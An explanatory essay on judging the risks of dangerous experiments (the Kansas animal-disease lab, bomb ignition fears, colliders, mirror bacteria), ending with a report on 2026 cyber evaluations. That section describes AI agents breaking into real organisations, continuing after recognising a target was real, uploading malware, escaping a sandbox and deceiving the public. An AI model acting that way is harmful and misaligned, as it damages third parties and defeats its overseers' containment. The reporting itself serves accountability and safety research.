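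The analysts now assumed that workers would always wear N95 respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter fine particles) around infected animals, which affected the result more directly. Scenarios without respirators had contributed about half the risk in 2010. Removing that half alone would have cut the 50-year chance from 70% to about 45%. The remaining annual risk still had to fall more than 500-fold to reach the 2012 figure.

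### How the event trees worked

The 2012 analysts built event trees for the different parts of the laboratory where virus could be present. They considered escapes through the air, in liquid waste, in solid waste and by way of a worker carrying the virus out. As the National Research Council describes the method, each branching point is a safeguard that either works or fails. Each safeguard has a probability of failure and two reduction factors, one for the virus that gets past it when it works and one for the virus that gets past it when it fails. The analysts multiplied the numbers along each branch, for 142 possible events.

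To illustrate with invented failure rates, suppose that the 400 million virus particles an infected pig emits each day have to pass through two filters in sequence. A working filter lets through 0.03% of the virus, and a failed one lets through all of it. Each filter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed on any given day.

| Outcome | Particles released that day | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if a tenth of each filter's failures also affect the other |
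|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters work | 36 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One fails | 120,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 560 |
| Both fail | 400 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The third column comes from multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 to get the chance that both filters fail. In the last column, one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a crew that installs them both badly. Each filter is as reliable as before, but both are 100 times as likely to fail together, and the average release rises from about 680 particles a day to about 41,000. A third filter would help much less than you would expect from multiplying the probabilities if the same crew installed it too.

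### Dependence and missing failures

The 2012 reviewers found that the analysts had treated all events as independent. They warned that this could seriously underestimate the total risk and rank its causes incorrectly.

The Department of Homeland Security's 2008 draft environmental statement already included a good example of dependence between failures. In 2007, a new level 4 laboratory in Atlanta lost both its main and backup power supplies for an hour, which shut down the system that keeps air flowing inwards. The laboratory had not yet started working with pathogens. An analyst who multiplied the separate failure rates of the two supplies would have thought such a power cut extremely unlikely.

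But the reviewers found that some of the 2012 event trees omitted power failures and leaks outside the containment area. Even a perfect model of how failures depend on one another would not have accounted for the omitted ones.

The analysts also seemed to treat equipment as either working fully or not at all, but equipment can deteriorate without setting off an alarm. A steriliser that kills most of the virus, but less than it should, would fit neither case.

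### Human error and masks

In 2010, the analysts concluded that human error was the most likely cause of a release, and the first reviewers agreed. In 2012, the analysts used very low error rates that did not seem to come from published research or experience. In at least one pathway, they assumed that the laboratory's workers would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled people elsewhere.

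The analysts assumed that a mask would fail 2.5% of the time, citing a study of people in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The reviewers pointed out that about 75% of the masks in that study had failed. The other evidence came from controlled laboratory tests, which leave out much of what happens when someone is handling a struggling cow.

The reviewers also questioned whether masks were needed. Foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere didn't require them, and experiments with a few strains had shown that showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers from infecting animals in another room. If the same is true of other strains, the analysts overestimated this pathway in 2010, and part of the reduction they claimed for it in 2012 came from that overestimate.

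### How small errors multiply

The analysts also underestimated how much virus would be released. For accidents such as spills during shipment, they assumed 36,000 plaque-forming units of virus per millilitre. The reviewers said that typical laboratory cultures contained 100,000 to 10 million, and sometimes 100 million. For virus in the air of animal rooms, the analysts relied on two sources and omitted at least four other studies that had found much higher concentrations. The two sources measured only the virus that animals breathed out, not virus from urine, faeces and saliva.

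Errors of this kind multiply along the branches of a tree. If three numbers on the same branch are each ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low, which is about the gap between the 2010 and 2012 annual risks. The analysts described their inputs as conservative, but the reviewers found many of them optimistic.

The averaging method could make this worse. The analysts calculated results with low, middle and high values, then weighted the middle one at 90% and the other two at 5% each. Suppose the middle value is 100, with a 5% chance of a value below 1 and a 5% chance of one above 10,000. Their weighting gives an average of about 590. If the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true average is about 5,000, because a few very large values contribute most of it. The reviewers called the weighting ad hoc and inconsistent with the mathematics of probability.

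They also wanted a proper sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain inputs to see how much the result changes. Without one, they wrote, the figures gave a "false sense of precision".

### Earthquakes and tornadoes

Some of the errors overstated the risk. The analysts ranked earthquakes as the most likely cause of a release, although eastern Kansas has few of them. They used the hazard from slow shaking, with a period of one second, which mainly affects tall buildings. The laboratory is low and more sensitive to fast shaking. The reviewers thought this made the estimated frequency of dangerous shaking about 20 times too high. The analysts also ignored how strong the building would be, which could exaggerate the chance of a release by several more factors of ten.

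For tornadoes, the analysts assumed that all the available virus would escape once the wind reached about 260 miles an hour. They had no calculation of how the building would break at different wind speeds.

These errors don't usefully offset the optimistic ones. The 0.11% came almost entirely from natural disasters, whose risk the reviewers thought the analysts had overestimated. Correcting that alone would have lowered the total even further, to around one release in a million years. The laboratory's real risk depended mainly on operational accidents, which made up only about 5% of the total and whose estimates were the least convincing part of the analysis.

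### Level 4 pathogens

The laboratory would also have a level 4 area, mainly for viruses that can kill people as well as animals. The 2012 analysts considered only Nipah and Hendra viruses there, and only the dangers of working with large animals. They left out tornadoes and earthquakes, which they had ranked as the main threat in the rest of the building. They covered post-mortem examinations in only one scenario, although cutting up an infected animal with knives and saws is among the most dangerous work in such a laboratory.

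Some of the numbers were also very poor. To estimate the dose that would infect a person or a cow, the analysts took the dose that killed hamsters and scaled it up by body weight. Toxicologists do this with chemicals, but a virus multiplies after it enters the body, so infecting a heavier animal doesn't necessarily take a larger dose.

The assumed size of a Nipah outbreak was 71,400 animals, an average across 14 past outbreaks. According to the National Research Council, over a million pigs died in the cull that followed Malaysia's outbreak, and no pigs were culled in the other 13. The average is not close to the size of any of them and would mislead anyone planning for the next outbreak.

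Manhattan's hospital was another weakness. It was smaller than those in big cities, with 150 beds and one infectious disease doctor, and the 2010 reviewers thought it lacked the facilities for patients with level 4 infections. The city also lacked the isolation that surrounding water gives an island.

### Expected loss

Analysts often summarise a risk as an expected loss, the annual probability multiplied by the cost. The 2010 figures give about $210 million to $1.2 billion a year. Multiplying the 2012 probability by the same costs gives about $200,000 to $1.1 million a year.

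The smaller expected loss sounds mild only because it averages a possible $50 billion disaster over many years without one. Ranchers would bear much of the loss, while Kansas State University and the city would get many of the benefits. An expected loss is useful for deciding how much to spend on another filter, but much less useful for deciding whether an industry should have to accept a small chance of disaster, especially when the probability is uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

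### The department's case

The Department of Homeland Security had a reasonable argument for building the laboratory somewhere. It wrote that no existing facility met the requirements of a presidential directive on protecting agriculture. The reviewers also accepted that the country needed to study foreign animal diseases.

DHS described its risk assessments as an "iterative" process in which each version would improve on the last. This is partly fair, since the first reviewers had called the 2010 analysis a first step and the second group found the 2012 version substantially better. The respirator rule was probably a response to the 2010 findings. But DHS had already chosen the site, so further analysis was unlikely to change the location, though it could improve the building and its procedures.

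Department officials told the reviewers in March 2012 that their level 4 analysis covered only large animals because that was how they had understood the earlier committee's criticism. The reviewers said the officials had misunderstood it.

The second group concluded that the 2012 analysis was "an insufficient basis on which to judge the risks", but did not say that the laboratory was unsafe. According to KCUR (2012), the group's chairman, Greg Baecher, said that whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a political decision that depended on how much risk people would accept. As the National Research Council describes it, the law withheld the money until the review was complete, so even an unfavourable review could meet the condition. Construction went ahead, with a groundbreaking ceremony in 2015.

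### Which estimate was closer?

The GAO's list of 14 known or suspected escapes of foot-and-mouth virus from 1960 to 2007 gives a rough check on the estimated risk. If operational accidents released virus only once in 970,000 years of laboratory work, it would have taken about 280,000 foot-and-mouth laboratories, all operating for the whole 48 years, to produce an expected 14 escapes. At the 2010 rate of 2.4% a year, 12 laboratories would have been enough.

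The true number, though unknown, was certainly nowhere near 280,000. Even if there were 100, the Kansas laboratory would have to be nearly 3,000 times safer than they were to match the 2012 estimate. Newer equipment should make it safer than the old vaccine plants on the list, but an improvement that large is hard to believe when so many past escapes involved human error. The 2010 figure fits the record better, although it may be too high for a modern building. (The comparison is looser for 2010, because that figure counts only escapes that infect animals outside.)

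The highest-ranked dangers changed along with the total, from contaminated objects and workers' airways in 2010 to earthquakes and tornadoes in the later assessment. This makes it harder to defend the uncertain totals, as analysts sometimes do, by saying that they still show which dangers matter most. The 2010 ranking was probably more useful, because managers can act on it by changing how people and equipment leave the building.

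### The laboratory in 2026

The laboratory held its ribbon-cutting in 2023. It cost $1.25 billion, up from an earlier construction estimate of $725 million reported by the Congressional Research Service. DHS transferred it to the Department of Agriculture in February 2024.

In July 2026, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general concluded in *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) that DHS had not properly configured the building or commissioned it (tested that its systems work as intended). DHS said it had finished commissioning in 2023, but the Department of Agriculture already knew of defects and had asked for an independent review. According to KSAL, the problems included interruptions to the air supply, rooms that did not seal properly, and missing gates to control the animals. The Department of Agriculture accepted the building anyway and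 has had to spend $75.8 million on repairs, with more repairs likely.

These faults affect the risk estimates because both sets of analysts described a laboratory that worked as planned. An event tree for a room that won't seal would start from different conditions. However, the inspections found the faults before anyone brought in the most dangerous pathogens.

As of August 2026, the level 3 and level 4 areas were still closed, and staff were doing lower-risk work, such as developing vaccines with inactivated viruses, according to Farms.com's *Agricultural Biodefense Infrastructure Faces Delays in High-Risk Pathogen Research* (2026). The Department of Agriculture promised to open the level 3 area by the end of 2026 but gave no date for level 4. The level 3 date may slip, because Farms.com reports that key biosafety repairs are targeted for completion in 2027. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas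 complained that the previous agriculture secretary had expected the laboratory to be largely operational by the end of 2024, according to his statement in Salina Post's *Moran responds to negative National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility report* (2026). A federal laboratory in Ames, Iowa, will take on some of the work in the meantime, according to *Build-out continues on state-of-the-art animal disease lab* (Thierry, 2026).

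The laboratory's record so far is therefore no evidence for or against either estimate for foot-and-mouth virus. Even after the work starts, a clean record will be weak evidence for many years, because the 2010 estimate implies a 79% chance of ten years without an outbreak. A single escape in those ten years would be much stronger evidence, because the 2012 estimate implies only about a 1 in 4,600 chance of one.

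## When is a siting analysis not enough?

A foot-and-mouth outbreak from the Kansas laboratory could cost tens of billions of dollars, but the virus infects only some kinds of animals, and officials could try to stop the outbreak by culling herds. Scientists have occasionally worried that an experiment could harm everyone on Earth. No site would be remote enough for such an experiment, so the only choice is whether to do it.

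### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In July 1942, physicists including Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski met at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes the meeting as a step towards the hydrogen bomb, because Konopinski suggested that tritium might be a useful fuel. Teller also raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

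Fusion heats the air, but very hot air also cools by giving off radiation, so the reaction can spread only if the heating is faster than the cooling. Bethe soon concluded that it wasn't, and in 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report. They made generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen would fuse and found that the air would still cool too fast. But they recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

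Testing the bomb on a Pacific atoll instead of in New Mexico would not have changed the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Everyone's safety depended on the physicists being right that this would not happen. Later tests support their conclusion, since even Bravo, about 600 times as powerful as Trinity, did not ignite the air.

### Particle colliders

Physicists had a similar argument about two machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) is at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three fears:

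- A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.
- Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A collision could then tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light and probably destroy all life.
- A collision might create a strangelet, a lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet.

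Putting the collider on the Moon might have helped with the black hole or the strangelet, but not with the change in empty space.

The main argument that colliders are safe relies on cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, some of these bodies should have disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates flies off at high speed and may pass through harmlessly. Two beams that meet head-on can leave slow-moving debris, which has more time to react with ordinary matter.

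In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any strangelets produced there would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars. Dangerous ones would destroy those stars, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. From this, the physicists calculated a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC. They admitted that someone could still hypothesize a kind of strange matter that escaped the argument, such as one that stopped growing at about the mass of the Earth.

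The reviewers for RHIC called the disasters "firmly excluded" and saw no reason to delay. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) likewise found "no basis for any concerns" about the LHC. These arguments are stronger in one way than any the planners had for Nevada, because something close to these experiments has already happened many times in nature.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. Chemists can already make some reversed molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of reversed molecules. Nobody has created one, but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that this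 might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. They explained that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Mirror proteins, for example, resist being cut into the fragments that help to trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them.

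Mirror bacteria would need food they could digest, but some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on these alone. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

An island laboratory might delay the spread of such an organism, but people could do little with the extra time. Doctors might treat some patients with new drugs, and farmers might plant resistant crops, but nobody could protect every forest and ocean.

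Adamala and colleagues also doubted that containment would be reliable. Engineers could make the bacteria dependent on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and high-containment laboratories have accidents. Once such a cell existed, someone could also deliberately remove the safeguard fairly easily. Isolating the first laboratory would not stop others from copying the method and leaving the safeguard out from the start.

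The main disagreement is over how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises a January 2025 meeting at which British experts said that reversed molecules might also make bacteria worse at causing disease. They did not know which effect would be larger, and they thought mirror organisms were at least decades away. The biochemist Andrew Ellington argued that mirror bacteria would be at a serious competitive disadvantage, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

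The evidence on immunity to mirror bacteria is mixed. Anthrax bacteria have a coat made of mirror-image amino acids, and a vaccine based on that coat produced antibodies. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* therefore concludes that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but that an important part of the immune response would probably fail. The British experts thought some current antibiotics would work. The simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* are less encouraging, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) expects only a few drugs to be useful.

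Researchers can investigate some of these questions safely. Ordinary bacteria fed on mirror nutrients face the same difficulty as mirror bacteria fed on ordinary ones, so *Microbial Primer* proposes growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients to see how well they adapt. This is a much better way to reduce the uncertainty than making a mirror bacterium. The AEC could begin with smaller bombs in Nevada and raise the limit as it learned more, but a RAND strategy reproduced in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns that containment might become impossible as soon as someone succeeds in making mirror bacteria.

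The case against creating mirror organisms depends on their benefits as well as their danger. Their most practical use would be making mirror molecules. WHO thinks improved chemical methods could produce enough of these, but the British experts noted that chemists can't yet make some promising ones at scale. Speakers at a meeting described in *Mirror life at the crossroads* were more enthusiastic and discussed mirror antibodies and mirror silk. Still, a somewhat cheaper supply of drugs and materials seems a poor reason to accept even a small chance of irreversible harm to much of life on Earth.

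Most of the disagreement about policy is over which research to restrict. Adamala and colleagues want to prohibit work aimed at making a mirror organism, as well as the production of a complete mirror genome or set of proteins, but not research on individual molecules. The British experts also wanted guidelines to prevent self-replicating mirror organisms, but opposed a ban on all mirror research.

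The US National Science Foundation gave $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have since refused to support such work and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. As of February 2026 there was no moratorium, although the scientists behind the warning did not believe that anyone was still trying to build them.

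### What if the analysis is wrong?

A calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained how to allow for the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake:

total probability of harm = (probability of harm if the analysis is sound × probability that it is sound) + (probability of harm if the analysis is flawed × probability that it is flawed)

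Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and that one report in a thousand of this quality is flawed. Suppose also that if the report is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = about 0.000001, or one in a million.

That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Checking for mistakes would help far more than refining the calculation, because the total would hardly change even if the refined figure were one in a trillion.

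The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the experiment would be if the report were wrong:

| Chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. If it is 10%, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw usually makes little difference. But a larger chance of a flaw can matter for larger risks too. Someone who gave the 2010 Kansas estimate a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and otherwise believed the 2012 one, should have put the chance of an escape over 50 years at 7% or more.

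Ord and colleagues divided mistakes into three kinds. Analysts can make an error in the calculation, as when engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. They can apply a good theory to an oversimplified picture of the situation, as the designers of Bravo did when they neglected one form of lithium. Or the theory can be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the rocks.

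Such mistakes are common enough to take seriously. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers.

The RHIC analysis had at least one gap. It used the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence that collisions are safe. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would always find that their own planet had survived, however dangerous the universe was, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this by considering when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. The corrected risk was below one in a trillion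 per year, so the analysis's conclusion still held. However, RHIC had already been running for five years when they found the gap.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz also needed about 30 steps to reach their figure of 2 in a billion. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the probability they calculated. Very small probabilities deserve suspicion because nobody can be that sure the calculation behind them is right. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), for example, reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

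A different argument for the same conclusion reduces the problem. Ord and colleagues describe how Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would be safe. The first was that the black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they don't, black holes made by cosmic rays should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would stop them, and its survival would be good evidence of safety. If they don't keep their charge either, any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers can still see.

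If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But a mistaken assumption shared by both arguments could invalidate them both.

### Could this argument block any experiment?

Critics can object that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe would be if the analysis were flawed, and this is the weakest part of the method. Ord and colleagues tried to get around the problem for the LHC by working backwards from the number of expected deaths someone might accept. Destroying the Earth would have killed about 6.5 billion people at the time, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the total probability of disaster to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that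 assuming so low a figure without further argument would be overconfident.

It is also reasonable to argue, at least for strangelets, that a mistake in the safety report would not make dangerous ones exist. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) lists five conditions that would all have to hold: strange matter is stable, its negatively charged forms are stable enough, the collider produces them, they survive while slowing down, and they then grow without stopping.

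If each of the five conditions had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster given a flaw would be 1 in 100,000, well below 0.15%. Multiplying that by a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw gives one in a billion, or about 6.5 expected deaths. These percentages are invented, and a mistake in the physics might make several of the conditions more likely at once. But they show that the dispute is mostly about one number, the chance of disaster given a flaw, which physicists can help estimate.

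A more general complaint is that the method could forbid anything. If tiny probabilities count, someone can block any activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this problem under the name "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but nobody can suggest how it would, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out.

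This works for pencils but is less help with a collider, because physicists have proposed specific ways a collider might cause a disaster. We then have to judge how plausible the mechanism is, how valuable the experiment is, and whether we could get the benefit another way. These judgments are rough, but refusing to make them means assuming that the chance of an undiscovered flaw is zero. The method is best used to decide how much checking an experiment needs, and is much less reliable for estimating exact probabilities.

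### Who judges the risk?

People who want an experiment to go ahead often judge its safety, partly because they know the most about it. Brookhaven asked four physicists to review RHIC. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment that was waiting for the collider to start. Another, Frank Wilczek, had already dismissed the black hole scenario in a letter to *Scientific American*. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes that the same letter mentioned strangelets as a speculative possibility and set off the public worry about them. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that later work in string theory undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why colliders could not make black holes.

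These physicists were well qualified, and their conclusion was probably right, but outsiders found several of the problems. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, observed that the reviewers first claimed very large safety margins from astronomy, then accepted in a revised version that strangelets with certain properties could invalidate all of those margins. He later criticised a statement in their first version that the calculated risk was 100 million times lower than safety required. The calculated risk was 2 in a billion per year, so the statement implied that a 20% risk per year would be acceptable, which is about a two in three chance of destroying the Earth within five years. The mistake did not affect the physics, but the report was supposed to reassure the public.

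Independent reviewers have less reason to overlook such mistakes. The National Research Council had no stake in the Boston or Kansas laboratories, and it found serious faults in both analyses. But an outside committee may share the assumptions of others in its field, and it usually sees only what the agency gives it. Its review may also begin after officials have chosen the site, as happened in Kansas.

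The public would struggle to check a calculation about strangelets but often notices what the experts have left out. Residents of Boston objected that the first study had ignored contagious diseases, and a state court agreed. The groups that sued over Cannikin pointed out that the AEC had omitted warnings from inside the government. Courts are less useful when the dispute is about physics. In 2008, an American court dismissed a case against the LHC for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was safe.

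These kinds of review work best together. People who run the experiment can supply the analysis, independent experts can look for flaws in it, and the public can challenge its scope before anyone chooses a site. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk and another argue that the danger is real, then having each criticise the other. Opponents of an experiment can be biased too, so their calculations need the same scrutiny.

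Researchers sometimes speak out against their own interests. Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had hoped to create them, and most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first. Their warning is more credible because it went against their own plans. But it would be unwise to rely on researchers to do this every time. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, one of the group, imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror organisms are safely contained and asking everyone to trust it.

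### What would consent require?

Even a perfect analysis can't determine whether a risk is acceptable to the people who bear it. The RHIC reviewers recognised this in their revised report and declined to say what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable.

Consent to a local risk would require at least that the people exposed know about the danger, including what the experts are unsure of, and can refuse. The people of St. George could not consent to fallout while officials were telling them it was harmless. The Bikini islanders were asked to leave, but they could hardly refuse the navy that governed them. People also need a chance to reconsider if the plan changes, for example if five planned tests become 120.

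Agreement from the nearest town isn't enough if the harm can spread beyond it. Kansas wanted its laboratory, but ranchers in other states, whom an outbreak could ruin, had no vote. A remote site has fewer neighbours who have to agree, but it doesn't reduce the number of people farther away who might be exposed.

Individual consent is impossible for an experiment that could harm everyone, because any one of eight billion people could veto it and future generations can't be asked. The best substitute is probably a public decision, made before the work becomes possible, by governments that represent the people at risk. The supposed danger from the LHC was to the whole planet, but CERN had 20 member states when it started the collider. Compensation, which the United States eventually paid to people downwind of its nuclear tests, couldn't replace consent, because a global catastrophe might leave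 nobody to pay or be paid.

WHO reports that the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria particularly wanted low- and middle-income countries to join the discussion, because the effects there could be disproportionately severe. Few of those countries are likely to build the first mirror cell, but a fair process would still have to give them a say in whether anyone else may build one.

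## What did AI systems do outside their tests in 2026?

During cyber tests in 2026, AI systems from at least four developers broke into real organisations. An AI evaluation ought to be easier to isolate than a bomb or a virus, because a computer can only reach systems it is connected to. Some of these tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and in the most damaging case the agents first broke out of a sandbox. Britain's AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, and some of them tried to deceive members of the public.

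### Why run the tests this way?

Before releasing an AI model, a developer wants to know how much it could help someone attack computers. Released models usually have filters that block requests for such help. If the filters stay on during a test, a poor result could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that a filter stopped it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tests with reduced safeguards to learn what its models can do and to decide which safeguards the released version needs.

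Whether to allow internet access is a separate choice. AISI allowed it so that agents could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. Irregular, a firm that runs cyber tests for several developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some scenarios are too unrealistic without internet access.

Testing without filters removes one barrier, so the test environment has to contain the agents. The agents in Anthropic's tests still had their ordinary safety training, but it didn't stop most of them. Anthropic thinks the missing filters would have stopped them.

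AISI's tests also lacked the usual monitoring, and it had none designed to watch an evaluation as it ran. The lack of monitoring is harder to justify than switching off filters, because watching an agent's internet traffic doesn't make the agent less capable. But monitoring is difficult to do well. Almost everything an agent does in a cyber test looks like an attack, and Irregular says existing tools flag most legitimate actions too.

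### Connected by mistake

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of those runs. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

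Irregular supplied the test environments for all six runs. The agents had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Anthropic told the agents that this was a simulation without internet access, and believed so itself. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open, and the agents used it.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. They took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the agent eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop.

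In the second, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software registry. The program stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the agent had written in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

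In the third case, an agent running on an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The agent stopped once it determined that the company was unconnected to the exercise.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its report, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

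The first count was too low because the search had missed a batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no cases beyond the four, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The wider search makes another missed batch less likely, but it still relies on software to detect break-ins in the transcripts.

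Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend). By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to both. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task and tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet. It considered these cases more serious than the similar behaviour described in its earlier safety reports, and arranged a review of at least eight weeks.

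The later explanation is more convincing. A false belief about the environment can account for the start of each attack, but not fully for the four runs in which the agent recognised a real company and carried on. (In two of them, the agent reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.)

### One mistake, several developers

Semafor reports that Meta's and OpenAI's models also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. A commentary in SC Media explains that in OpenAI's case, which was separate from the Hugging Face attack described below, the instructions again said that there was no internet access when there was.

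*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes the Google case from press reports. In May, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations, once by guessing a password and twice by using credentials that people had left in public. Google said that Gemini misidentified the sites as part of the test and stopped each time, though only after gaining access. Google did not announce the incidents at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. It had published no technical report when Raftari wrote in September, so outsiders could not check that judgement.

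Irregular says its customers' disclosures all trace back to one evaluation scenario and are not materially separate incidents. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, answered that a shared cause doesn't make them a single incident. Anthropic's report supports him, because its three July incidents involved three different fictional scenarios.

Irregular says that models from different developers attacked the same real website. Adding up the organisations in each developer's report could therefore count one victim several times.

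The developers' precautions were also less independent than they looked, because several companies relied on the same firm, Irregular, to keep their tests offline. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and, according to Semafor, later cut off internet access for the models it tests.

### Connected on purpose

In late July, AISI ran seven AI models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, knowing that the agents had internet access. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

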